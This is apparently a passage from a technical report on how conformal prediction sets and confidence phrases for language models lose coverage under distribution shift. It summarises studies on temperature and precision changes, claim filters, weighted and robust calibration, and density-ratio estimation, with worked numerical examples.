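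In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found larger losses of coverage as the questions became harder. Their method trains models to reason and uses conformal thresholds to decide how many answers to sample for each problem. They trained and calibrated Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K with a target of 88%. They then measured coverage on other benchmarks and compared it with the total variation bound.

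| Test questions | Estimated distance | Lower limit | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

The limits are half a point lower than the formula above gives, because Fayyazi and colleagues subtract an extra 1/(n + 1) that the proof doesn't need.

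Coverage stayed above the limit every time, but this is weaker support for the bound's practical use than it appears, because the researchers estimated the distance between the scores instead of measuring it. They based the estimate on other features of the questions, such as how often the model solved them and how many words they shared with the calibration questions. Two sets of questions can be alike in these features and still have very different scores, and then the calculated limit would be too high.

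Coverage fell on harder questions partly because the score depends on how often each answer appears among the model's samples. An answer that never appears gets the worst possible score, and the right answer is more likely to be missing from the samples when the question is harder. Adding easier questions to the calibration set would make coverage on harder questions worse, since they would lower the threshold further.

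### New settings for the same model

Coverage can also fall sharply when the questions and the trained model stay the same but whoever runs the model changes its numerical precision or temperature. Lower precision stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and slightly changes its outputs. The model divides its raw token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens likelier, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

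The question from the start of the report can illustrate how temperature alone affects a prediction set. Its four options had probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and each option's nonconformity score is 1 minus its probability. If each option is a single token, changing the temperature to T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Candidate | Score at temperature 0.5 | Score at temperature 1 | Score at temperature 2 |
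|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| D | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Suppose calibration at temperature 2 gave a threshold of 0.85. At that temperature, the prediction set is {A, B, C}. If the operator lowers the temperature to 0.5 and keeps the threshold, the set shrinks to {A, B}. The change doesn't alter the model's ranking of the options or add any information about which is right, but if C is right, the set no longer contains it.

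In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured how far coverage falls when a model's precision or temperature changes after calibration. They tested eight open models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, at three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) and four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). For their main test, they ran the models at 4 bits and temperature 0.5, using thresholds calibrated at each of the 12 combinations. The calibration sets had between 2,500 and 8,000 questions, so small samples can't explain the results.

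These are the average coverages over the eight models, with a 90% target.

| Task | Same settings | Average of the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions with up to ten options) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 categories) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing an action on a phone) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

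The last column averages each model's own worst case. On MMLU-Pro, the lowest figure for a single model was 44.3%. Coverage can't fall by more than the total variation distance between the score distributions, so the drop from 90.2% to 50.8% means that this distance was at least 0.39 on average.

Lower precision was not the main cause. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the temperature at 0.5 and averaged over all three levels of precision, coverage on MMLU-Pro was almost the same as before, at 64.8% on average and 52.0% at worst. When they kept the precision at 4 bits and averaged over the four temperatures in use, the figures rose to 84.2% and 71.9%. Coverage fell most when the temperature in use was low, as the worked example suggests. On DBpedia-14, though, results varied widely between models, with worst-case coverage in this second comparison ranging from 22% to 89%.

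Some models gained coverage. With thresholds from other settings, Qwen2.5-7B covered 94.6% of the DBpedia-14 texts on average, compared with 90.8% with its own. This probably happened because the model was right more than 90% of the time, so its own threshold left some sets empty. Lowering the temperature makes first-ranked answers more probable, which lowers their scores, as it does for A in the table, so fewer of them exceed a threshold set before the change. The same change in temperature can therefore reduce coverage on hard questions and raise it on easy ones.

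Confidence phrases have the same weakness if they depend on agreement between samples. Suppose a system says "almost certain" when at least 19 of 20 sampled answers agree. For one question, the model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2 at temperature 1, so the system would say "almost certain" about 7% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the first answer's probability rises to 0.94, and the system would say "almost certain" about 67% of the time. If a developer had established a lower bound on the accuracy of "almost certain" answers at temperature 1, that bound would no longer apply.

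### Guarding against unknown settings

An operator who knows the new settings can run the same labelled questions through the model again and compute a new threshold. This takes computing time but no new labels, and in the test it kept average coverage at or slightly above 90%. This is harder for a developer who uses a model that someone else runs, because they may not learn that its settings have changed.

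For this case, Doula and Mühlhäuser tested two conservative fixes. The simpler one, max-threshold calibration, computes a separate threshold for every combination of settings the developer lists and always uses the largest. A larger threshold can only add candidates to a set, so coverage is at least 90% under every listed combination. The guarantee doesn't extend to unlisted combinations or to a new version of the model.

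The second repair estimates which settings are in use. It computes how large the new question's prediction set would be under each of the 12 thresholds, and a small classifier uses these sizes to list the plausible settings. The method then uses the largest threshold among the listed settings. It has to divide the 10% error rate between two possible mistakes: leaving the true settings off the list and leaving the right answer out of the set.

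| Method on MMLU-Pro | Average coverage | Average number of options in a set |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold from the same settings | 90.2% | 7.1 |
| Largest of the 12 thresholds | 91.9% | 7.5 |
| Largest plausible threshold | 97.1% | 8.6 |

Max-threshold calibration appears to enlarge the sets only slightly here because the models ran at temperature 0.5, which already needed one of the largest thresholds on this benchmark. An operator using temperature 2 would get much larger sets than necessary. The increase also varied between tasks. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the average set on DBpedia-14 grew from 3.5 of the 14 categories to 6.0 with the largest threshold and to 10.8 with the second repair.

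The second repair was more complicated and gave larger sets, so it had no practical advantage in this test. For two of the models, it reached 100% coverage on MMLU-Pro by returning nearly every option. Even with the correct threshold, the sets held about seven options, which would be hard to turn into a useful sentence.

Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried calibrating on a mixture of all 12 combinations of settings. This guarantees 90% coverage on average if the combinations occur in the same proportions in use as in the mixture. It doesn't guarantee 90% for someone who uses only one combination. At 4 bits and temperature 0.5, for example, coverage on MMLU-Pro was 68.6%.

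### New text for a claim filter

The filters that delete doubtful claims from long answers also depend on the model that writes the text. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the text reaching the filter changes. They applied Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal factuality method and gave the writing model a reference text for each question, as a system that looks up documents would.

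In one test, they calibrated the filter on 50 examples of GPT-4's writing from Mohri and Hashimoto's study and then applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For comparison, they also calibrated it on 50 of Qwen3-4B's own answers. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of filtered answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest on competition mathematics.

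People checked the GPT-4 claims, whereas GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled the others, so the comparison changed the labeller as well as the model that wrote the claims. With calibration sets of only 50, coverage also varies by about 4 points from one set to the next. But a developer who reuses a published calibration set would face all of these differences at once.

Some methods of scoring claims seemed to withstand the change. They used small models trained to judge whether a passage supports a statement. But they kept false claims out by deleting many true ones as well, and they were not reliably robust when Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two other small models.

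In another test, the researchers used GPT-5-nano to rewrite 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers as plausible false ones. To make the false claims convincing, they kept only those that a model judged it might have produced itself. As the share of planted claims rose, the share of answers without a false claim dropped sharply below the target, partly because a single remaining false claim makes the whole answer count as a failure.

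Raising the target helped in some cases, but the filter then deleted most of the true claims. A more direct remedy is to plant false claims in the calibration answers too, so that calibration accounts for them. When the test answers had 25% planted claims, calibrating on answers with 10% was not enough to bring the filter back to its target. Calibrating on answers with 25% was enough, but far more of the filtered answers were empty.

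Empty answers make the usual success rate misleading, because they count as free of false claims. Chen and colleagues therefore propose four further measures.

- The non-empty rate is the share of filtered answers that still contain at least one claim.
- Non-vacuous factuality is the share of these non-empty answers that contain no false claim.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question.
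- Conditional sufficient correctness is the same share, but counts only questions for which the unfiltered answer had enough information. It shows how much useful content the filter itself destroys.

For example, suppose 90 of 100 filtered answers contain no false claim, but 60 of those 90 are empty. The filter meets a 90% target, yet only 30 of the 40 non-empty answers, or 75%, are free of errors. A system that labeled each of those 40 answers "90% sure that everything here is true" would be overconfident by 15 points. Recalibration can therefore restore the formal guarantee but leave users with fewer answers, and those answers can still be less reliable than the target suggests.

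### Would stronger models lose less coverage?

None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026. The largest model tested under a shift was LLaMA-13B, from 2023, and Chen and colleagues' tests of changed text used models with at most 4 billion parameters. The total variation bound holds for models of any size, but coverage could fall by a very different amount in stronger models.

A stronger model more often assigns high probabilities to correct answers, so fewer correct answers are close to the threshold. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on DBpedia-14 suggest that a model with more than 90% accuracy may gain coverage when its temperature drops. That advantage would disappear on questions hard enough that the model often fails, which are the ones where its users most need a warning.

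A larger scoring model may not be enough to fix a claim filter either. Chen and colleagues compared scoring models of different sizes, without any shift, and found no consistent benefit from larger ones. Filters that used Qwen3-0.6B kept enough information to answer the question about as often as filters that used the 32-billion-parameter version.

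## What can be guaranteed when only the mix of questions changes?

Suppose a company calibrates a model on 200 questions, half medical and half historical, and then finds that 90% of its users' questions are medical. The calibration set still shows how well the model handles each subject, but it has the subjects in the wrong proportions. The company can correct this by giving each medical question more weight and each historical one less.

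### Weighting by the density ratio

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, worked out which weights restore the guarantee. The right weight is the density ratio, which is how much more common a kind of question is in use than in the calibration set. For medical questions it is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and for historical ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Weighted conformal prediction then sets the threshold in the same way as the method that gives recent questions more weight. Here each calibration question's weight is its density ratio w(xᵢ), and the new question's weight is its own ratio w(x) instead of 1. Calibration question i therefore holds the share

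pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

of the total, and the threshold is again the smallest score for which the calibration questions at or below it hold at least 1 − α.

The new question's weight counts towards the total but not towards the share below the threshold, because nobody knows the score of its right answer. This weight replaces the "+ 1" in the ordinary formula.

Suppose the right answers to the 200 questions have these scores.

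| Possible threshold | Medical answers at or below it | Historical answers at or below it | Their total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 84 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 170.6 |
| 0.85 | 90 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 181.8 |

With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction takes the 181st smallest score, which is 0.72. If these shares are typical, its coverage in use is 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 97%, or about 85%. For a new medical question, the weights add up to 201.8, and 90% of that is 181.6. The weighted threshold is therefore 0.85, and coverage rises to about 91%.

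This is still an average, with about 90% for medical questions and 99% for historical ones. The company could instead set a separate threshold for each subject. That would give at least 90% in both, and therefore in any mix of them, without a density ratio. Weighting is useful when the questions don't fall into a few groups that each have enough calibration questions.

### Why the weights work

Suppose calibration questions are equally likely to be medical or historical, while nine in ten new questions are medical. If we have one calibration question and one new question, and know only that one is medical and the other historical, the medical question is nine times as likely to be the new one. Their weights, 1.8 for the medical question and 0.2 for the historical one, have the same ratio.

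The proof by Tibshirani and colleagues applies this reasoning to all n + 1 questions. When the questions are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, each question's chance of being the new one equals its share of the total weight. The score of the new question's right answer therefore behaves like a random draw from all n + 1 scores with these shares as probabilities, and it is at or below the weighted threshold at least 90% of the time. Tibshirani and colleagues call this property weighted exchangeability. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the shares, so the weights only have to be right relative to each other.

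Unlike ordinary coverage, weighted coverage can be far above its target, because one question may have a large share of the weight. If the new question has more than 10% of the total weight, its set contains every candidate. When the calibration weights add up to 200, this happens for any kind of question that is more than about 22 times as common in use as in calibration. For kinds of questions that can't occur in calibration, the ratio is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

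### The effective sample size

Unequal weights make the threshold depend on fewer questions. Statisticians describe the loss with the effective sample size, a rule of thumb for how many equally weighted questions would be as informative:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In the example, the effective sample size is 200² / (100 × 1.8² + 100 × 0.2²), or about 122. The formula for the spread of coverage between calibration sets then gives a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, up from about 2.1.

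The loss is much worse if the calibration set contains few questions of the kind that users ask. With 10 medical and 190 historical questions, each medical question would have a weight of 18, and the effective sample size would be only 12. The threshold for a new medical question would then have to be at least as high as the highest of the ten medical scores.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, deliberately changing the mix of test cases. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the outcomes, and weighting with the true ratios covered 90.8%. Weighted coverage varied more between random splits of the data than ordinary coverage did without a shift. The smaller effective sample explains the extra variation, because the ordinary method's coverage varied about as much on unshifted data when it had only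 n_eff calibration cases.

### Using the weights for phrases

The same correction applies to confidence phrases. Suppose a system marks 100 medical and 100 historical answers "almost certain", and 92 of the medical ones and 99 of the historical ones are right. Their accuracy is 95.5% in the even mix but 92.7% when 90% of such answers are medical.

The binomial lower bound doesn't directly apply to weighted answers, but the developer can keep every medical answer and a random one in nine of the historical ones. This leaves about 111 answers in the new proportions. If 103 of these are right, the lower bound is about 87%. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) uses this technique, called rejection sampling, to build prediction sets whose coverage holds with high probability over the draw of the calibration set.

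### What has to stay the same

These guarantees assume pure covariate shift, in which the chance of each answer being right, given the question, does not change. The model and its settings must also stay the same, as in ordinary conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) extends weighting to some cases in which the relation between questions and answers also changes, but only if the change is structured.

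The weights must also capture every difference in the mix that affects the scores. If the medical calibration questions come from exams but users describe their own symptoms, a weight of 1.8 for "medical" corrects for the change in the share of medical questions but not for any difference in difficulty. Weighting by subject is enough only if users' questions within each subject come from the same distribution as the calibration questions.

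### When nobody knows the ratio

A company rarely knows its density ratios. It usually has labelled calibration questions and a log of users' questions without right answers. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, proved that no method can use these two sets of questions to guarantee coverage for every possible covariate shift and still give informative sets.

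They consider methods that promise an error rate of at most α in use, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data. If such a promise holds for every distribution with covariate shift, then for almost every possible answer y,

P(the set leaves out y) ≤ α + δ.

With α = 10% and δ = 5%, almost every possible answer, however absurd, must appear in the set at least 85% of the time. The lemma concerns numerical answers, but Qiu and colleagues note that a similar result holds for answers from a fixed list. If the same figure applied to questions with four options, the sets would contain at least 3.4 options on average.

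A finite sample can't separate covariate shift from other shifts. Questions differ in endless small details, and the questions in use may share a detail so rare in calibration that no calibration question has it. The right answers to these questions may also follow a different pattern. This would still be covariate shift, because the answers depend only on the question. A method that allows for this possibility has to allow for any answer.

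Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) proved in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* that a finite-sample guarantee with informative sets requires knowing either the density ratio or the distribution of answers to each question completely in advance.

### Two estimates instead of one

Both groups therefore settle for coverage that approaches the target as the data grow. They estimate the density ratio and also how the model performs on each kind of question, and they combine the two so that an error in one estimate does little harm. For a given threshold, Qiu and colleagues estimate the share of new questions whose sets miss the right answer as

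average of m̂(x) over the new questions + average of ŵ(x) · (miss − m̂(x)) over the calibration questions.

Here m̂(x) is the estimated chance of a miss on question x, ŵ(x) is the estimated density ratio, and "miss" is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. The second average is close to zero if m̂ is right, whatever the weights are, and it corrects the errors in m̂ if ŵ is right.

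In the medical example, a threshold of 0.72 misses 16% of medical and 3% of historical answers, so the true miss rate in use is 14.7%. Suppose the estimated medical miss rate is too low, at 10%, or the estimated weights are 1.4 and 0.6 instead of 1.8 and 0.2.

| What is wrong | Using m̂ alone | Using the weights alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only m̂ | 9.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Only the weights | 14.7% | 12.1% | 14.7% |
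| Both | 9.3% | 12.1% | 13.5% |

Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust. When both parts are wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so two moderately good estimates can give a good result.

Qiu and colleagues' method, PredSet-1Step, computes an upper confidence limit on the miss rate for each possible threshold. It then picks the threshold that gives the smallest sets while keeping this limit below the target. In large samples, the miss rate is at most 10% with a confidence close to the chosen level. Yang and colleagues use a doubly robust estimate of the threshold itself. Their sets are generally smaller, but the miss rate may often slightly exceed 10%.

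Neither guarantee bounds how far a company's coverage could be from 90% with the data it has. Qiu and colleagues' theory also requires an upper limit on the density ratio, so every kind of question that users ask must be reasonably common in the calibration data.

### Estimating the ratio for text

The usual way to estimate a density ratio is to train a classifier to tell new questions from calibration questions. If it gives a question the probability p̂(x) of being new, the estimated ratio is

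ŵ(x) = p̂(x) / (1 − p̂(x)) × (number of calibration questions / number of new questions).

For example, suppose we pool 200 calibration questions, 100 of them medical, with 200 new questions, 180 of them medical. An accurate classifier gives a medical question a 64% probability (180/280) of being new. The odds are 180 to 100, which is the correct ratio of 1.8.

The method doesn't require correct answers to the new questions. It worked well in the test on wing noise, where two kinds of classifier both led to 91.0% coverage. But each case in that test had only five features. Even with so few, one of the classifiers sometimes gave a 100% probability that a case was new, which made the ratio infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues had to limit its probabilities to between 1% and 99%.

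Text has far more features, and a good classifier can often tell two sources of questions apart almost perfectly. With equal numbers of questions from both sources, a 99% probability that a question comes from the new source gives it a weight of 99, and 99.9% gives it a weight of 999, so an error of less than one percentage point can change the weight tenfold. The classifier might also rely on something that doesn't affect the language model's accuracy, such as whether users greet the chatbot before asking. The weights would then be extreme even if coverage had not changed.

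Xu, Yu and Huang (2025) point out in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* that most theoretical results on estimating density ratios assume the ratios are bounded, though unbounded ones are common. Lin, Li and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate the ratio directly from text.

### Domain-shift-aware conformal prediction

Lin and colleagues designed their method, DS-CP, for a batch of new questions without known answers.

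1. **Embed.** A small language model turns every question into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Questions with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. **Estimate the weights.** A classifier learns to tell the embeddings of new questions from those of calibration questions, and its probabilities give a density ratio ŵᵢ for each calibration question.
3. **Regularise.** The method replaces the new question's own weight by a fixed number λ, normally the largest weight of any calibration question.
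4. **Set the threshold.** It takes the smallest score for which the calibration questions at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight Σ ŵᵢ + λ. This threshold applies to the whole batch.

The third step prevents DS-CP from returning every candidate just because a question is unusual. If the calibration weights add up to 200 and a new question has a weight of 50, the new question holds 20% of the total, and ordinary weighting returns every candidate. If the largest calibration weight is 5, DS-CP gives the new question only 2.4% of the total. When all weights are equal, DS-CP is the same as ordinary conformal prediction.

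Replacing the weight also gives up Tibshirani and colleagues' exact guarantee. Lin and colleagues prove instead that, if λ is at least as large as every calibration weight,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ E[πᵢ dᵢ],

where πᵢ is the share of the total weight that calibration question i holds. This is the bound that Barber and colleagues proved for weights fixed in advance, extended to weights estimated from the questions. As before, dᵢ measures how much the sequence of scores changes when question i and the new question trade places, now given the weights.

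Calculating the sum that the bound subtracts requires right answers to the new questions. The sum is generally above zero even if every estimated ratio is exactly right. Lin and colleagues also show that, under some independence assumptions, the sum is at most 2L times the average weighted distance between the embeddings of the calibration questions and the new one, where L is a limit on how quickly the distribution of scores changes from one embedding to another. A company can measure these distances, but L is unknown.

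The theorem therefore explains when DS-CP should work but doesn't give a company a coverage level it can promise. Coverage will be close to 90% if questions with similar embeddings are about equally hard for the model. But they may not be equally hard, since changing one number in a mathematics problem can make it much harder while hardly changing its meaning.

Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on 16 open models, including Llama 2, Mistral-7B and early Qwen models, using six-option questions from MMLU. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, which gave 272 ordered pairs for each model. The target coverage was 90%.

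With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and several models missed the target on more than half of the pairs. DS-CP raised the median coverage of every model and reduced the number of pairs below the target, though some remained. It also made the prediction sets modestly larger. Results were similar across three embedding models and three kinds of classifier.

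To check that DS-CP did more than enlarge all sets, Lin and colleagues compared each pair's coverage before and after applying it. Coverage rose most where it had been lowest and hardly changed where it was already sufficient. This is encouraging, but raising the threshold everywhere could produce a similar pattern, since 75% coverage has more room to rise than 95%, and they did not test that alternative. Part of the gain may come from λ, which raises the threshold when a few questions hold most of the weight. When the researchers reduced λ, the sets became smaller and coverage fell below the target for some pairs with large shifts.

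### Unknown mixtures of known groups

Estimation is easier if the new questions come from the same groups as the calibration questions and only the proportions change. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate the probability λ̂ₖ that a new question belongs to group k. The threshold is the smallest score q for which

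Σ λ̂ₖ · mₖ(q) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where nₖ is the number of calibration questions in group k and mₖ(q) is how many of them score at or below q. In the medical example, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, a threshold of 0.85 gives 0.9 × 90/101 + 0.1 × 99/101, which is exactly 0.9.

Coverage is at least 90% if the classifier's probabilities are the best possible ones. A version that averages the probabilities over a batch of new questions only needs that average to match the true proportions. This weaker condition is still hard to meet when groups overlap, because the right probabilities depend on the unknown mix. For example, a question about the history of medicine is more likely to come from a medical user if most users are medical. If every question clearly belongs to one group, the method amounts to using a separate threshold for each group.

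Wang and colleagues also tried a version that does not need known groups. It keeps the calibration questions most similar to the new one and weights them by similarity, but has no proven guarantee. They tested it by trying to flag a chosen share of Llama-3-8B's false answers to a changing mix of trivia from TriviaQA and school mathematics from GSM8K. The share flagged varied widely between mixes with an ordinary threshold, but stayed closer to the target with the new version. However, the test was favourable because trivia and mathematics problems are easy to tell apart.

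### Matching the questions directly

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) presents a method for covariate shift that weights the calibration cases to resemble the new cases on average across many features, without estimating density ratios. The method also limits how large any weight can be. In theory, the error in coverage depends on how much mismatch remains after weighting and on a term proportional to 1/√n_eff, where n_eff is the effective sample size. More extreme weights can reduce the mismatch, but they also reduce n_eff.

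The bound is a very loose guarantee. With an effective sample size of 122 and 95% confidence, its second term alone is 56 percentage points. Reducing that term to 5 points would require an effective sample size of about 15,500.

A selective version also drops new cases that have no close counterpart in the calibration set. In tests on predicting molecular properties, it kept half of the new cases. Laghuvarapu and colleagues measured the average gap between actual and target coverage, for targets from 50% to 90%.

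| Method | HIV data | BBB-Martins data |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 18.5 points | 42.4 points |
| Classifier weights | 29.7 points | 39.6 points |
| KMM-CP | 8.7 points | 31.9 points |
| KMM-CP, selective | 1.3 points | 21.3 points |

On the HIV data, which record whether a molecule stops the virus from replicating, classifier weights gave worse coverage than no weighting. On the BBB-Martins data, which record whether a molecule passes from the blood into the brain, even the best method's coverage was far from the target. The selective method's results include only the cases it kept, so part of the improvement comes from leaving out the hardest ones.

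Laghuvarapu and colleagues did not test the method on text. A language model could use the same idea by stating its confidence only on questions that resemble the calibration set, and otherwise replying that its confidence is untested on this kind of question.

### When the mix of right answers changes

Under label shift, the weights depend on the right answer instead of the question. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this version of weighted conformal prediction to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021). For example, if the model that sorts claims into true and false is calibrated on an even mix and used on a forum where four claims in five are false, false claims get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and true ones 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Because the right verdict on a new claim is unknown, the method tests each candidate verdict with the weight the claim would have if that verdict were right.

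The company can estimate the forum's mix from the model's own verdicts. Suppose that in calibration the model calls 90% of false claims and 20% of true claims "false". If it calls 76% of the forum's claims "false", then 80% of all the forum's claims must be false, because 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%.

A simpler method is to compute a separate threshold for each verdict, using only the calibration claims whose correct verdict is that one. This works for any mix. But it requires a short list of answers that mean the same thing for every question, so it can't be used for open questions or for multiple-choice questions on which "B" means something different each time.

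### What unlabelled questions cannot reveal

Every method in this section assumes that something stayed the same, and a log of users' questions isn't enough to confirm that assumption. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved the consequence for methods that guarantee coverage for each class of right answer, such as "true" and "false", in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*.

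The proof compares two cases for a forum with claims about health and politics. In the first, only the health claims are false, and the model gives them a low probability of being true, so a low threshold for "false" is enough. In the second, the political claims are also false, but the model gives them a high probability of being true, so the threshold has to be higher. The forum's claims have the same wording in both cases, and the labelled calibration claims, which come from elsewhere, are also the same. A method that uses no labels from the forum must therefore produce the same sets in both cases, however many unlabelled claims it collects. To cover the false claims in the second case, it has to add "false" to many of the sets for political claims, which makes those sets needlessly large in the first.

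The result doesn't contradict the guarantees for covariate or label shift, because those assumptions exclude one of the two worlds. However, the company can't tell from unlabelled claims whether that exclusion was right.

Han and colleagues also showed that results can be unpredictable when developers rely on old labels. They tested models that classify images and recorded movements, using a 90% target and a separate threshold for each class. When a model trained on one set of recordings was tested on another, overall coverage was 49% and coverage for the worst class was almost zero. When the images changed from sketches to photographs, using separate thresholds instead of a single one raised coverage for the worst class from 46% to 62%. But average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78%, and the prediction sets nearly tripled in size.

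The remedy is to label some of the new cases. To guarantee 90% coverage for all K classes at once with probability 1 − δ, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least

ln(δ/(2K)) / ln(0.9)

labelled cases per class, rounded up. With fewer, it has to include that class in every set. For two verdicts and δ = 5%, this comes to 42 true and 42 false claims from the forum. Those numbers only make an informative threshold possible, and the sets may still be much larger than necessary. Halving the tolerated error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels.

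When a class is rare, the company has to label even more claims, because it can't pick out the ones in that class without knowing the answers. If only one claim in 20 on the forum were true, the company would have to label about 840 claims to find 42 true ones.

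## What can be guaranteed when the shift is unknown but limited in size?

Worst-case methods can be used when a company doesn't know what changed, and so can't weight its calibration questions correctly, but can assume a limit on the size of the change. The company chooses a measure of distance between distributions, assumes that conditions in use lie within some distance of the calibration data, and sets the threshold for the most harmful distribution within that distance. The guarantee then covers new subjects, new facts and model updates, provided the shift stays within the limit.

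### Calibrating at a higher level

The simplest limit is on the total variation distance between the distribution of calibration scores and the distribution of scores in use. Coverage can't fall by more than this distance, so if the distance is at most 0.05, a user who wants 90% coverage can calibrate at 95%.

| Limit on the distance | Level to calibrate at | Fewest calibration questions |
|---|---|---|
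| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 19 |
| 0.09 | 99% | 99 |
| 0.099 | 99.9% | 999 |
| 0.10 | 100% | no number is enough |

Once the limit on the shift reaches the target error rate α, only a set containing every possible answer is guaranteed to meet the target. If α is 0.10, for example, a shift of 0.10 could push the scores of a tenth of the right answers above any threshold. Those misses alone would use up the 10% that the user accepts, so the threshold would have to be high enough to include all the other right answers.

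Real shifts can be much larger than this. The worst changes of settings that Doula and Mühlhäuser tested on MMLU-Pro moved the scores by a distance of at least 0.39 on average. With a limit that high, any set that guarantees coverage of 61% or more must include every answer. Yet max-threshold calibration restored 90% coverage under those changes without returning every option. A list of settings is more informative than a limit on distance, because the limit also allows for shifts that no change of settings would cause.

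### Limiting how much more common a score can become

The total variation limit is strict because it lets the replaced cases have any score, including scores that never occurred in calibration. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, used a different family of distances, called f-divergences. Let r be the density ratio, here of a score instead of a kind of question. The divergence is

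D = E[f(r)],

averaged over the calibration distribution, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. With f(r) = (r − 1)², this is the chi-squared divergence, which equals the variance of the density ratio. In the earlier example of medical and historical questions, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, so the divergence between the two mixes of questions is 0.8² = 0.64. The divergence between the scores can't be larger than the divergence between the questions and answers that produce them.

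Cauchois and colleagues showed that the worst case is easy to compute. Suppose a threshold covers a share β of the calibration scores. The most harmful shift makes all the scores below the threshold rarer by one factor and all those above it more common by another, so the only unknown is the coverage that remains. With a chi-squared limit of ρ, this is

β − √(ρβ(1 − β)).

The user chooses β so that the result is 90%. The threshold is therefore an ordinary conformal threshold at a higher level, and this level depends only on ρ and the target, not on the data. (A small further correction allows for the size of the calibration set.)

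| Chi-squared limit | Level to calibrate at for 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.6% |
| 0.1 | 96.1% |
| 0.64 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 99.2% |

The level never reaches 100%, because the method assumes that scores that could not occur in calibration remain impossible after the shift. The method is still conservative. In the medical example, the weighted threshold of 0.85 covered 94.5% of the calibration answers, but a company that knew only the size of the shift, 0.64, would need a threshold that covered 98.8% of them.

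A limit on total variation distance fits the same scheme. *Robust Validation* excludes this case for technical reasons, but *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, gives the corresponding formula for the remaining coverage, which is the simple rule above, max(0, β − ρ).

Cauchois and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers, using new test images that other researchers had collected by following the original procedures for two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The data still shifted, and ordinary conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust version had higher coverage on both, and its prediction sets were not much larger.

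### Small changes everywhere and large changes in a few cases

Neither kind of limit deals well with a small change that affects every score. Suppose scores can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and a model update adds 0.01 to each. The old and new scores then have no values in common, so the total variation distance is 1 and the chi-squared divergence is infinite. But raising the threshold by 0.01 would restore coverage.

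Aolaritei and colleagues therefore used the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which has two parameters. Every score may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of the cases may change in any way at all. The safe threshold is

(the score at level 1 − α + ρ) + ε.

With α = 0.1, ρ = 0.02 and ε = 0.03, the user finds the threshold for 92% coverage and adds 0.03. If the 92% threshold is 0.75, the robust threshold is 0.78. Setting ε to 0 gives the total variation rule again, so ρ still has to be smaller than α.

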